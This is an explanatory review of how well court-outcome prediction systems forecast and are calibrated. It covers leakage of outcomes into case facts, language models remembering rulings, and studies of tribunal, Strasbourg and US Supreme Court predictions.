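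Human readers can't easily work out the verdict from the facts as a court has written them. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task*, paid 41 final-year students to read the facts of fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights and decide whether the court had found a violation. The students were right 51% of the time. Law students who had studied the court scored 48%, and computer science students 49%. Classifiers have scored far higher on facts from the same court. They may have learned real legal patterns from thousands of cases, or they may be using traces of the outcome that people overlook.

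### The UK Employment Tribunal study

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how much such traces contribute. The UK Employment Tribunal hears disputes between workers and employers, and one judgment often decides several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages. The team predicted the outcome of each claim separately, using 33,158 claims from 13,253 tribunal judgments. Claimants won 39.5% of the claims and lost 48.8%. The rest ended some other way, for instance with an order for more evidence.

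The model received a short description of each claim (such as "discrimination due to age") and a summary of the facts, typically about 80 words. A language model extracted the descriptions from the judgments. The summaries came from an earlier collection, *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), whose facts are the judges' accounts of what the two sides stated. The prompt used to generate the summaries was meant to exclude the outcome. A language model also labelled the outcomes of the 32,030 training claims, and a human expert labelled those of the 1,128 test claims.

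Watson and colleagues scored the results by macro-F1. The F1 score for wins, for example, combines the share of the model's "win" labels that were correct with the share of actual wins it found. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for win, loss and other, so the rare "other" category counts as much as the common ones. A perfect score is 100.

The team's best interpretable model used the 5,000 most frequent three-word phrases and gave each one a weight for or against each outcome. DeepSeek, a language model, then reviewed the phrases without access to the weights or outcomes and flagged 200 (4%) as likely to give the result away, such as "respondents failed to". The team compared several versions of the model with two law PhD students specialising in employment law, who read the same descriptions and summaries.

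| Who or what predicted | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Model with all 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Model with only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.1 |
| Full model, with flagged phrases masked in the test | 60.9 |
| Model retrained without the flagged phrases | 61.6 |
| Legal experts | about 51 |

A model given only a list of which of 200 stock phrases appeared in a text did better than specialists who read all of it. DeepSeek, when asked to predict the outcomes, scored 47 without examples and 54 with five. The students also marked the test claims whose text gave away the result. About a quarter of the claims (289) were marked by at least one student, and nearly all the standard classifiers scored higher on these than on the others.

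The list of 200 phrases is rough, though. When a law professor and a PhD candidate independently checked 30 phrases, they agreed with each other on 73% of them, and the professor agreed with DeepSeek on only 53%. One flagged phrase that counted heavily towards a win was "unauthorised deduction from", which is how a claimant would normally begin a complaint about unpaid wages. Some of the 56.1 therefore probably reflects the type of claim, which is known from the first day.

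Watson and colleagues answer the sceptics by pointing to the retrained model, which lost less than one point. They conclude that judgments are contaminated but usable, provided that researchers look for the leaks and remove them. The result shows that the model doesn't depend on the flagged phrases, but not that the remaining 61.6 reflects forecasting ability, because the other 4,800 phrases come from the same summaries and masking a phrase doesn't change which facts the judge chose to include. A direct check would require the forms that the parties filed before the hearing, which researchers largely can't get.

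### The same cases before and after judgment

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg makes that check possible. Before it examines the merits of some complaints, it publishes a summary of the facts as the applicant describes them, with questions for the government concerned. This "communicated case" often appears years before the judgment. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, paired these documents with the facts sections of the eventual judgments. They trained the same kinds of classifier on each, using earlier years for training and a later year for testing. These are the macro-F1 scores for one of them, a neural network adapted to long documents:

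| Test year | Facts from the judgment | Communicated case |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 82 | 66 |
| 2017 | 84 | 66 |
| 2018 | 83 | 67 |
| 2019 | 92 | 64 |
| 2020 | 56 | 60 |

In 2019 the classifier was correct in 92% of cases using the judgment's facts and 65% using the communicated case. Always guessing "violation" would have been correct 58% of the time, so the classifier beat that baseline by 34 percentage points with the judgment's facts and by 7 with the communicated case. The 2020 results did not follow this pattern, and Medvedeva and colleagues could not explain why after checking the length of the texts, their vocabulary and the mix of countries.

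The neural networks usually beat a simple phrase-counting model on the judgments but not on the communicated cases. This suggests that much of their advantage came from recognising how judges write after deciding. The facts in the judgments were slightly longer, but trimming them to the length of those in the communicated cases made little difference to the phrase-counting model's performance.

Some of the drop must have another cause, because a communicated case contains only the applicant's side. The experiment can't separate the loss of hints about the outcome from the loss of real evidence. This hardly matters to an applicant who wants a forecast, since she doesn't have the government's evidence either. The 65% is also a fairly generous figure for a product trained on judgments, because these classifiers were trained on communicated cases. The study did not train a model on judgments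 and then test it on live complaints.

Medvedeva and colleagues also describe a study of misconduct complaints against American lawyers, in which Branting and colleagues tried to predict which complaints the bar association would investigate. Models using only the text of the complaints reached an F1 of at most 0.52. Adding the codes that intake staff had assigned after reading the complaints raised the score to 0.70. Someone inside the association can legitimately use those codes to make predictions, but the person writing the complaint doesn't have them.

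### When the model has already read the ruling

Language models create a second kind of leakage. Even if the prompt contains only documents from before the decision, the model's training data may include the ruling, a news story about it, or a later case that cites it. If so, a test on old cases partly measures memory.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested whether language models can follow an instruction to ignore everything after a certain date, using nine models and 470 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on questions resolved before and after their training data ended, but they did not. One reason, according to Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, is that language models can't reliably tell which parts of their knowledge come from after the date. A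 model trained on data that includes the outcome may also give the winner's precedents more weight without mentioning the ruling.

Testing only on recent cases is better, but it is easy to choose the wrong starting date. Developers publish a "knowledge cutoff", the date when a model's information is supposed to end. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past this date and that some developers state no cutoff at all. The model's release date is a safer limit, though a developer can still add newer information through the standing instructions that accompany each conversation.

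Zhang and colleagues built a method for finding leaks in a model's stated reasons. The method splits the reasons into single factual claims and searches for the date each became public. It then reruns the model with different subsets of the claims to estimate how much each one moves the prediction (its Shapley value, the average change from adding that claim over every possible order). The leakage score is the share of the total influence that comes from claims that became public after the forecast date. If three claims have influences of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and only the second is too recent, the score is 0.15 / 0.50, or 30%.

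The team first applied this to general forecasting questions. With only an instruction about the date, three models scored 1.0% to 5.2% on questions resolved before their training ended, and 0.2% to 0.6% on questions resolved afterwards. Giving the models web search restricted to earlier dates made the results worse. Even on the newer questions, whose answers the models could not have remembered, 17% to 19% of the influence came from information that was too recent. Websites edit old pages and report unreliable dates, so a date filter doesn't keep later facts out.

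Removing leaks barely changed the quality of forecasts for 100 US Supreme Court cases. Zhang and colleagues report one minus the Brier score, so higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% gets 0.75. Their Qwen model scored 0.815 with a date instruction alone, with 11.7% leakage. Adding date-filtered search raised leakage to 32.5% but the score to only 0.835. When the software also checked each claim and discarded the recent ones, leakage fell to 5.9% and the score was 0.818. The same checks cut the score from 0.704 to 0.613 on a task of ranking shares at the start of the Covid pandemic. They attribute the Supreme Court result to the precedents, statutes and arguments that decide a case being mostly public before the ruling. This is better evidence than the tribunal result that useful signal remains after leaks are removed, because the model at least worked from information that predated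 the decision.

But the method examines only the reasons the model writes down. A model could remember a ruling, justify it entirely with a precedent from the 1990s and get a clean score. Testing on cases decided after training avoids this problem. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) compared 100 older American cases with 90 decided after February 2026. With a date instruction, one Qwen model scored 0.757 on the older cases and 0.707 on the new ones, and a later Qwen model scored 0.675 and 0.647. Memory would produce such drops, but the new cases may have been harder, and 90 is a small sample. Both models did worse on the new cases than a constant forecast of 50% would have.

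The second of these models seems to be the one that scored 0.815 in the earlier experiment, so the choice of cases and prompts can matter more than the leaks. Zhang and Stadie also found a way to train models not to use facts from after a given date. The training rewards accuracy only when none of a group of sample answers cites later facts, and otherwise rewards citing fewer of them. This raised the scores on the older cases to 0.804 and 0.741 while keeping leaked claims below 1%. The method requires access to a model's internal weights, so a law firm that rents a commercial chatbot can't use it.

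### Why a calibration curve does not carry over

A predictor trained on judgments can sort live cases into stronger and weaker ones and still give badly wrong win probabilities, even if its calibration curve was perfect in testing.

Suppose courts have decided 1,000 claims, half of them strong and half weak. Claimants won 70% of the strong claims and 30% of the weak ones. Judges wrote "failed to establish" in 60% of the judgments against claimants and in none of the judgments for them.

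| Type of claim | Won | Lost, phrase present | Lost, phrase absent | Share won when phrase absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (500) | 350 | 90 | 60 | 85% |
| Weak (500) | 150 | 210 | 140 | 52% |

A predictor trained on these judgments learns to forecast a 0% chance of success whenever the phrase appears. Otherwise, it gives strong claims 85% and weak ones 52%. On other judgments from the same court, these forecasts exactly match the actual success rates, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

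When a new claimant describes her case, no judge has ruled, so the description doesn't contain the phrase "failed to establish". The predictor treats the absence of the phrase as evidence that she will win, because most losing cases in the training data contained it. In a live case, its absence is not evidence either way. A strong claim gets 85% when its chance is 70%, a weak one gets 52% when its chance is 30%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) rises from zero to about 0.19. With $100,000 at stake and $20,000 in costs, a claimant with the weak claim who relies on the prediction will refuse any settlement offer below about $32,000, when she should accept anything above $10,000.

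The direction of the error depends on which outcomes leak. If the judgments had revealed only wins, the forecasts would be too low. If they had revealed 60% of both wins and losses, the cases without any such phrase would be won at the true rates, so the errors would cancel out. Even then, a predictor that learned the meaning of "was unfairly dismissed" from judgments would give almost any claimant who wrote it a very high chance of winning. The phrase may be a finding in a judgment, but it is only an allegation in a claimant's own account.

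The forecasts have to be adjusted using cases described in the same kind of text that clients will supply, along with the eventual outcomes of those cases. Recalibrating on more judgments doesn't help, because the forecasts already match the results in judgments. Conformal prediction based on judgments doesn't help either, because its guarantee requires new cases to resemble the old ones.

### What a sound test needs

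A forecasting system should be tested on text that its intended user would have had when she needed the forecast. For someone deciding whether to apply to the Strasbourg court, that means her own account and perhaps the rulings of her national courts, because the communicated case doesn't exist yet. For a law firm, it may mean its own written submissions. Medvedeva and McBride allow judgments as training material, as long as the test uses only documents from before the decision.

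The test cases should also come later than the training cases, as in Lera and colleagues' study of 102,721 civil cases. A random split lets a model learn from 2019 rulings and then "predict" one from 2015, which hides the effect of changes in the law. Time order alone isn't enough, since the classifier that scored 92 on Strasbourg judgments had trained only on earlier years. A language model should be tested on cases decided after its release, and any search tool it uses should not reach later pages. Claims from one judgment should stay on the same side of the split, as they did in the tribunal study, or the model may learn about a test claim from others in the same judgment.

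A calibration test also needs a realistic mix of outcomes. Medvedeva and colleagues discarded older violation cases until half of their training cases were violations, but violations made up 58% to 67% of the test cases from 2018 to 2020. Balancing the training cases is reasonable for comparing two kinds of text, but a predictor trained this way will tend to underestimate applicants' chances unless someone corrects for it. The test must also score the probabilities themselves. The tribunal and Strasbourg studies scored only the labels, so they can't show whether outcomes given a 70% probability occurred about 70% of the time.

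Medvedeva and McBride think the most dependable test is to collect data on pending cases and wait for the rulings. Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues describe a website in *JURI SAYS* that does this for the Strasbourg court and shows its predictions beside the actual decisions. But the rulings often take years, and by then a vendor may have replaced the predictor several times.

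## How well calibrated trained models are

Feature models and text classifiers fit their probabilities to the outcomes of past cases, so there is some reason to expect that outcomes they give a 70% probability will happen about 70% of the time. Most developers never check this and report only how often the model picked the right outcome. Where researchers have checked, the raw probabilities of text classifiers were usually far too close to 0% or 100%, and a simple correction removed most of this error on similar cases.

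### Overconfidence and a one-number repair

In *ClassActionPrediction*, Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues (2022) ran what they believe was the first calibration test of this kind on legal text. Their classifiers are small by today's standards, so the results are dated, but using the complaint as input avoided leakage from the ruling.

The team collected 10,761 US class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of a large group, and labelled each one a win or a loss. They extracted the allegations from about 8,800 of the complaints and trained four classifiers on them. BERT was pretrained on general English text and the other three on legal text. The calibration errors in the table are in percentage points.

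| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE before temperature scaling | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 65% | 23.4 | 5.1 |
| LegalBERT | 66% | 24.8 | 3.1 |
| CaseLawBERT | 66% | 25.7 | 2.6 |
| LegalRoBERTa | 66% | 28.0 | 1.9 |

Most of the initial error must be overconfidence, because with two possible outcomes, the probability a classifier gives the outcome it picks can't fall below 50%. A classifier that is right 65% of the time can therefore be underconfident by at most 15 points. Temperature scaling, which adjusts every probability with a single number, removed most of the error. The classifiers were worse calibrated than similar classifiers on general language tasks, such as recognising paraphrases, both before and after scaling. Semo and colleagues suspect the classifiers' low accuracy is the cause.

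Scaling did not make the forecasts more informative. A calibrated classifier that is right 65% of the time assigns its predicted outcomes an average probability of about 65%, so many clients would hear a figure not far from 50%.

The labels are a bigger problem. About 99% of the "wins" were settlements, and 83% of the "losses" were uncontested dismissals. As Alexander and colleagues found for federal cases, a claimant who withdraws may have received money privately. A 70% win probability from these classifiers therefore means roughly a 70% chance that the record will show a settlement, whatever its size. The team also split the cases at random instead of by date.

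Legal experts from the team's company and final-year law students read 200 of the complaints, predicted the outcome of each and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They were right 53% of the time, and 60% on the 45 cases they rated 4 or 5. Longformer, a classifier that can read longer documents, was right on 63% of all the cases and 67% of those 45. Its ECE was 5.1 points before scaling and 2.3 after, compared with 17.5 for the human readers. With 200 cases in five groups, chance alone can give a perfectly calibrated forecaster an ECE of three to six points, so the improvement from scaling may be noise. The gap between the classifier and the human readers is probably real, but its size depends on what probability a rating of 4 out of 5 stands for.

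Classifiers that predict outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights were also overconfident. Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error from the one that Xu and colleagues trained, but it took a temperature of 5.5, which lowers a forecast of 99% to 70% and one of 90% to 60%.

Calibration errors were largest where the judges had disagreed. Each test question asked whether a state had violated a given article of the European Convention on Human Rights in a given case. On the 112 questions with a split vote, expected calibration error (ECE) was 30 points before scaling and 8 after, compared with 23 and 3 on the 1,463 unanimous ones. Much of the remaining 8 points could be due to chance because the sample is small, but the classifier also predicted outcomes less well on split votes, with an F1 score of 54 out of 100, compared with 69 on unanimous ones.

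The classifier had more trouble with the cases that divided the judges, but among the split votes, its difficulty with a case had almost no relation to how evenly the judges had split (a correlation of −0.07). Xu and colleagues also tried training on the judges' vote shares, so that a vote of six to one counted as 86% for a violation. That cut ECE only from 24 points to 22 and lowered the F1 score from 68 to 65. Temperature scaling worked much better, but only for facts as the court had written them up. Nobody has shown that a prediction based on an applicant's own account would be within 3 points of the truth.

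### Choosing which forecasts to trust

Selective prediction only requires a predictor to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Santosh and colleagues studied what helps with this, using about 11,000 Strasbourg cases, with those from 2001 to 2016 for training and those from 2017 to 2019 for testing. They ran all 80 combinations of five language models, four confidence measures and four training methods on three tasks. The tasks were to identify the articles the applicant had invoked, the articles the court found violated, and the violated articles when given the list of invoked ones.

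The usual measure of confidence is the probability the classifier gives its own pick. Monte Carlo dropout did better on all three tasks, but it takes more computing. It runs the same case through the classifier many times with random parts switched off, and measures confidence by the average answer or by how much the answers vary. Penalising the classifier during training whenever it was more confident about a wrong answer than about a right one also helped, and did not reduce accuracy. Penalising expected calibration error (ECE) directly made both accuracy and the confidence measures worse.

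Language models trained on legal text ranked their answers better than one trained only on general text. Among legal models of the same size, however, those trained on more Strasbourg documents ranked their answers worse. Santosh and colleagues suspect that these models had picked up superficial patterns in the court's documents. They also conclude that larger models tend to be overconfident, but they had only one pair of models that differed just in size, and the larger of the two did best at identifying the invoked articles.

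"Overconfident" has a narrow meaning here because the scores depend only on the order of the confidence figures. They don't show whether predictions made with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. The team also calls the task retrospective classification, because the facts come from court judgments.

### Fifty-six Supreme Court cases

Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, comes closer to a real forecast. He took Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, and trained it further on the votes of US Supreme Court justices in the 2010 to 2023 terms. He tested it on the term that began in October 2024, so it could not have memorised the rulings. Other language models turned the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of the oral argument into structured notes, which he used as the input. If any of those models had been trained on text about the rulings,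 the notes could have contained hints of the outcomes.

For each justice in each case, the model gives the probability of a vote to reverse the lower court. Stiglitz then simulates each case 10,000 times, drawing a vote for each justice and allowing the votes to be correlated. The forecast for the case is the share of simulations that end in reversal.

The model correctly predicted 74% of the 501 votes and 82% of the 56 cases (46 cases). Always guessing reversal would have been right for 65% of votes and 73% of cases (41 cases), because the justices choose their own cases and mostly take ones they are inclined to reverse. An online crowd of forecasters, who could wait until just before each ruling to predict, did better than the model on votes, with about 80% right, but worse on cases, with 76%.

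Stiglitz describes the model as well calibrated and gives these figures:

| | Votes (501) | Cases (56) |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.058, with ten bins | 0.09, with three bins |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Brier score of always giving the base rate | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Squared error removed, compared with the base rate | about 25% | about 18% |

The last two rows are calculated from his counts of reversals. He compares the model with a forecaster who is always certain of reversal and would score 0.35 on the votes, which is an easier benchmark than the base rate. The model still shows clear skill against the base rate. Its slightly lower Brier score for cases doesn't mean that its case forecasts are better, because reversals were more common among cases than among votes, which makes it easier to score well on cases.

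The ECE figures are weak evidence for or against good calibration. By chance alone, a perfectly calibrated predictor would have an ECE of about 0.08 on 56 cases in three bins. On 501 votes in ten bins it would have about 0.04, or somewhat more because votes in the same case depend on one another. The measured values are only a little higher, so the test found no serious miscalibration, but it was too small to detect a moderate amount.

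If anything, the case forecasts look too cautious. Stiglitz reports that the model was right in every case where it gave its predicted outcome at least a 75% chance. A calibrated predictor should get some of those cases wrong unless there are very few of them. The average predicted chance of reversal was about 65%, while the Court reversed 73% of the time. With only one term of data, both gaps could easily be due to chance.

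Yet the same model picked reversal too often. It predicted 47 reversals when there were 41, and it missed eight of the 15 cases in which the Court affirmed, including five of the six unanimous ones. This can happen even when the probabilities are well calibrated or a little low, because a model that gives nearly every case a probability of reversal above 50% will pick reversal in nearly every case. The picks alone therefore give a distorted idea of the forecast.

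The timing of the forecast matters more to a client. When Stiglitz retrained the model without the oral arguments, its accuracy fell to 70% for votes and 71% for cases. Always guessing reversal would have been slightly more accurate for cases. Much of the model's advantage came from what the justices asked in court, months after the parties had decided to litigate. The model correctly predicted six of ten criminal procedure cases and 11 of 12 judicial power cases, but these groups are too small to show much. Stiglitz warns that one term is a small sample and that the Court changes. He now posts forecasts for pending cases, which will be a better test.

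### Near-certain forecasts in ordinary cases

Few people ever have a case before the Supreme Court. The study by Lera and colleagues is more relevant to ordinary claimants because it covers contract, employment, injury, property and other civil disputes. Its test set contains 20,545 cases, and the model made a forecast at each of their 143,444 filings.

The team used only information a litigant could have known. They removed the filing that recorded the result and everything filed on or after its date. When the model looked up similar earlier cases, or the track record of a judge or law firm, it could use only cases that had ended before the new one began. The model predicted the right outcome for 61% of filings, with an AUROC of 0.81 for wins, 0.79 for losses and 0.74 for settlements.

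The model's most confident forecasts were well calibrated. When it put the claimant's chance of winning above 90%, the claimant won 97% of the time, and when it put the chance of losing above 90%, the claimant lost 95% of the time. But only about one filing in twenty, roughly 7,000, got such a forecast. These filings came from fewer than 7,000 cases, since a case with 30 filings counts 30 times.

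Many of these near-certain cases were probably never seriously contested. Lera and colleagues found that injury cases, cases in state courts and cases between individuals were easier to predict, and that business, intellectual-property and property disputes and cases involving companies were harder. Only about a quarter of the filings with the clearest forecasts came from cases that settled, compared with more than half of those with fairly clear forecasts and about a third of those with the least clear. This is probably because defendants who are sure to lose often don't respond, and judges throw out hopeless claims. Near-certain forecasts are useful to an insurer sorting thousands of files, but a client paying a lawyer to weigh a settlement offer will seldom have such a case.

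### The middle of the range

A win probability of 40% or 60% is useful only if claimants with that forecast win about that often. Lera and colleagues call their forecasts calibrated, but they report no expected calibration error (ECE) or Brier score in the main text or appendices, and they describe no recalibration step. One chart plots the share of claimants who won against the predicted win probability, which amounts to a reliability diagram for wins, but they don't quantify the error. The only calibration result they give in numbers is the accuracy of the extreme forecasts.

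They do report that accuracy in the middle of the range falls to about one half, but a well-calibrated model could produce that result. A perfectly calibrated model that gives cases a 30% chance of a win, 20% of a loss and 50% of a settlement will predict settlement and be right half the time. An overconfident model could have the same accuracy, so the figure doesn't show whether the model is well calibrated.

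The published figures allow a rough check. Lera and colleagues measure the uncertainty of each forecast by its entropy:

H = −Σ p × ln p

Entropy, summed over the three outcomes, is 0 when one outcome has a probability of 100%, 0.80 when the probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10%, and 1.10 when all three are equally likely. The test set average was somewhat above 0.8, which means that the outcome the model rated most likely had an average probability of at most about 70%. That outcome was correct 61% of the time, so the model was overconfident by at most about 9 percentage points on average. It could also have been perfectly calibrated or underconfident.

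The evidence on where the model falls in that range is mixed. The team trained it on logarithmic loss, which, like the Brier score, is strictly proper and so rewards honest probabilities. They also had 691,746 filings, far more than the Strasbourg researchers. But they chose the model's settings by F1 score, which measures only the predicted outcomes, not their probabilities. The test cases are also later than the training cases, so any change in how often claimants win or settle would distort the probabilities.

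The predictions lean heavily towards the most common outcome, as they did with Supreme Court reversals. The published precision and recall imply that the model predicted settlement for about two thirds of the filings, although only 45% came from cases that settled. It predicted a win for just 40% of the filings from cases that claimants won, but when it predicted a win, it was right 77% of the time. The model's failure to predict a win is therefore fairly weak evidence that a claimant will lose. She would learn more from the probabilities it gives the three outcomes than from its single prediction, if someone had checked their calibration.

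### Why more information helped only the clear cases

The simpler version of the model, which used only basic facts such as the court, type of case and stage of the proceedings, was right for 58% of filings, only three percentage points below the full model. To see where the extra information had helped, Lera and colleagues sorted the test filings by the entropy of the full model's forecast and divided them into 15 equal groups.

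In the clearest group, the two models disagreed on only 3% of filings, and in those cases the full model was right 90% of the time and the simpler one 2%. In the least clear group, they disagreed on 45% of filings, and both were right about equally often, with the simpler model slightly ahead. The extra information raised accuracy by up to nine points in groups of low and medium uncertainty but did not improve it in the most uncertain ones.

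Two invented cases show how this can happen. In the first, the basic facts suggest a settlement, but the claimant won nearly all of the most similar earlier cases. The full model raises the chance of a win to 92%, and it is usually right. In the second, the similar cases were split equally among wins, losses and settlements. The full model lowers the chance of a settlement from 36% to 34% and raises the chance of a loss from 35% to 36%. Its prediction changes from a settlement to a loss, but the similar cases added almost no information, so the new prediction is no better than the old one.

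Part of the result follows from how the team sorted the cases. A case counted as clear if the full model was confident about it, and often the extra information was what made the model confident. Hard cases that became easy with that information therefore left the uncertain group, leaving only those where it did not help. Lera and colleagues found the same pattern with another kind of model and another measure of uncertainty, but they still sorted the cases by the model's own confidence. Sorting them by the simpler model's confidence would be a fairer test of whether more information helps with cases that looked hard at the start.

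When a forecast stays close to an even split after the model has read the whole file, more information of the same kind is unlikely to make the forecast more certain. It is unclear from the data whether the law leaves the result open in such cases or the decisive facts lie outside the court record, for instance in a witness's memory or an unfiled email.

### Hidden settlements and other states

At best, a model in this study could be calibrated to the court record, where a private settlement may appear only as a dismissal and so count as a loss. Lera and colleagues note that their settlement share of 34% is about half what an earlier study estimated for two federal districts. Suppose the model gives a claimant a 60% chance of losing, and a third of the recorded losses in cases like hers are really private settlements. Her chance of leaving with nothing is then 40%. The model would look calibrated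 in every test against the record, but its 60% figure might lead her to accept too low an offer.

Accuracy also fell, from 61% to 54%, when the team trained the model on some of the states and tested it on the others. The team did not report how well calibrated the probabilities were in that test. To stay calibrated, the model would have to become less confident as its accuracy fell, and nothing in its training teaches it to do that in an unfamiliar court. A lawyer in one of the other 38 states would need to compare the forecasts with results in her own courts before relying on the percentages, including the ones above 90%.

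## How well calibrated language models are when asked for a probability

A chatbot will give a win probability when asked, but its ordinary training doesn't tie that figure to the results of lawsuits. Few studies have tested such probabilities on legal outcomes, and those studies are recent and small. In the most detailed one, on European human rights cases, stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 16 percentage points for one model and 21 for another.

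### Three ways to get a probability

The simplest method is to ask for a figure, which the model writes like any other text.

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and a developer with access to these probabilities can use them instead. The developer asks whether the claimant will win, looks up the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and rescales them to add up to 100%. If "yes" has 42% and "no" has 18%, the win probability is 42/60, or 70%.

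Another method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If 14 of 20 favour the claimant, the estimated win probability is 70%. The result depends on the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) explains that at a temperature of zero, the model in theory always gives its most likely response. A model that gives "yes" a 70% probability would then answer "yes" 20 times out of 20, and the count would suggest a certain win. Even at a better temperature, the count measures how much the model's answers vary, which need not match how uncertain the court's decision is.

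Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared ways of asking on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They showed each model the four possible answers to a question in turn and measured its confidence in each, using the probability of the word "true", a stated percentage, or a phrase from "very low" to "very high" that they converted to a number. These are the expected calibration errors (ECE) for the larger models they tested:

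| Model | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

The errors are so large partly because three of every four answers shown were wrong, so a model that tends to endorse whatever it is shown does very badly. None of these models is among the strongest now available. Still, the same model on the same questions could look fairly well calibrated or very poorly calibrated depending on how the researchers asked. For all six models in the study, the stated percentage, which is what a client gets from a chatbot, did worse than the word probability.

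The models also reported higher confidence in an answer when it appeared in their own earlier message than when the same answer appeared in a user's message. The difference averaged 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the method. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a claim will succeed, and then how sure it is, may therefore get a higher figure than someone who pastes the same assessment into a new conversation as another person's opinion.

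### One event, two probabilities

The outcome of a single court case can't show which of two probabilities was right. *Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026) avoids this problem by using small invented populations for which the exact answer can be calculated. One population has 240 members in groups of 67, 85, 9 and 79, and a sensor gives a certain reading for members of these groups with probability 1/2, 9/10, 1 and 1/2 respectively. Given that reading, the probability that the member comes from one of the first two groups is (33.5 + 76.5) / 158.5, or 69.4%.

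Chen and Li asked Jev, a commercial service that returns probabilities instead of prose, about the same event in two ways. It returned 84% when asked whether the event was true and 97% when asked to choose between the event and its opposite. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.10 for declining to answer, a user should answer only when the probability is at least 90%. She would therefore decline if given the 84%, for a penalty of 0.10, but answer if given the 97% and be wrong about 31% of the time, for an average penalty of about 0.31. Across 1,000 such problems, changing the form of the question changed the decision in 32.8% of them.

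Some models failed an even simpler check, which is whether the probabilities they give for an event and its opposite add up to 100%. With a small Qwen model, the sum was too high by 80 percentage points on average. Anyone can run this check on a legal forecast by asking in separate conversations for the chance that the claimant wins and the chance that she doesn't. If the answers are 75% and 60%, at least one is wrong. Both may be wrong even if they add up to 100%. In Chen and Li's tests, this inconsistency accounted for only 11% to 52% of the average error, depending on the model.

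### The Supreme Court's 2025 term

Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued before the US Supreme Court in the term that began in October 2025. All four came out before the term began, so their training data could not have included the rulings. A single term is a small sample, and the newsletter Legalytics counts 56 signed decisions and 495 individual votes in this one.

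The models predicted some aspects of the decisions with surprising accuracy, but Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of their success at predicting individual justices' votes reflected the Court's ordinary ideological alignment, so a model could score well without analysing the legal issues. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court resolved on narrow, technical grounds.

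A score can hide a model's mistaken prediction that the justices would split along political lines. Suppose the Court reverses a ruling unanimously and a model predicts a 6–3 reversal with the three liberal justices dissenting. The model still gets the outcome and six of the nine votes right.

In *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*, Isgur, a legal analyst who edits the news site SCOTUSblog, reports the same tendency a term earlier. Isgur gave a popular AI model the briefs from each case of the 2024–25 term.

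| Vote | Share of cases, predicted | Share of cases, actual |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 21% | 42% |
| 6–3 | 42% | 15% |

Even if the model had correctly predicted every 6–3 decision of the term, only about 36% of its 6–3 predictions (15 of 42) would have been right. Stiglitz's model could pick reversal too often and still be well calibrated, because reversal was the most common outcome. That explanation is less convincing for Isgur's model, because 6–3 votes were much rarer than unanimous ones. Isgur tested only one model, which she doesn't name, and she doesn't report how often it picked the right winner, which is what most litigants want to know. Even so, litigants should be wary of paying for an appeal because a chatbot predicts that the justices will split along political lines.

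### Strasbourg cases with two recent models

In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) measured the calibration of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Each model read the facts of each case and gave a probability that the court had found at least one violation. The models also scored each paragraph of the facts from 0 to 1 by how strongly it suggested a violation. For comparison, Saka trained a simple word-counting model on 9,000 other cases.

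Neither language model ranked the cases clearly better than the word counts did. Opus 4.8 reached an AUROC of 0.83 and GPT-5.5 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the word counts. With 200 cases, each figure is uncertain by about ±0.05.

The probabilities themselves were less good, and one way of combining the paragraph scores made them far worse:

| Source of the probability | Brier score, Opus 4.8 | Brier score, GPT-5.5 | ECE, Opus 4.8 | ECE, GPT-5.5 |
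|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own figure for the case | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Plain average of its paragraph scores | 0.205 | 0.212 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Paragraph scores combined by formula | 0.451 | 0.453 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Half of the 200 cases ended in a violation, and giving every case 50% would have produced a Brier score of 0.25. The models' probabilities reduced that error by about a fifth. On 200 cases, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of very roughly 0.07 by chance. The models' ECEs of 0.16 and 0.21 therefore probably reflect real miscalibration, though the difference between them may not be meaningful.

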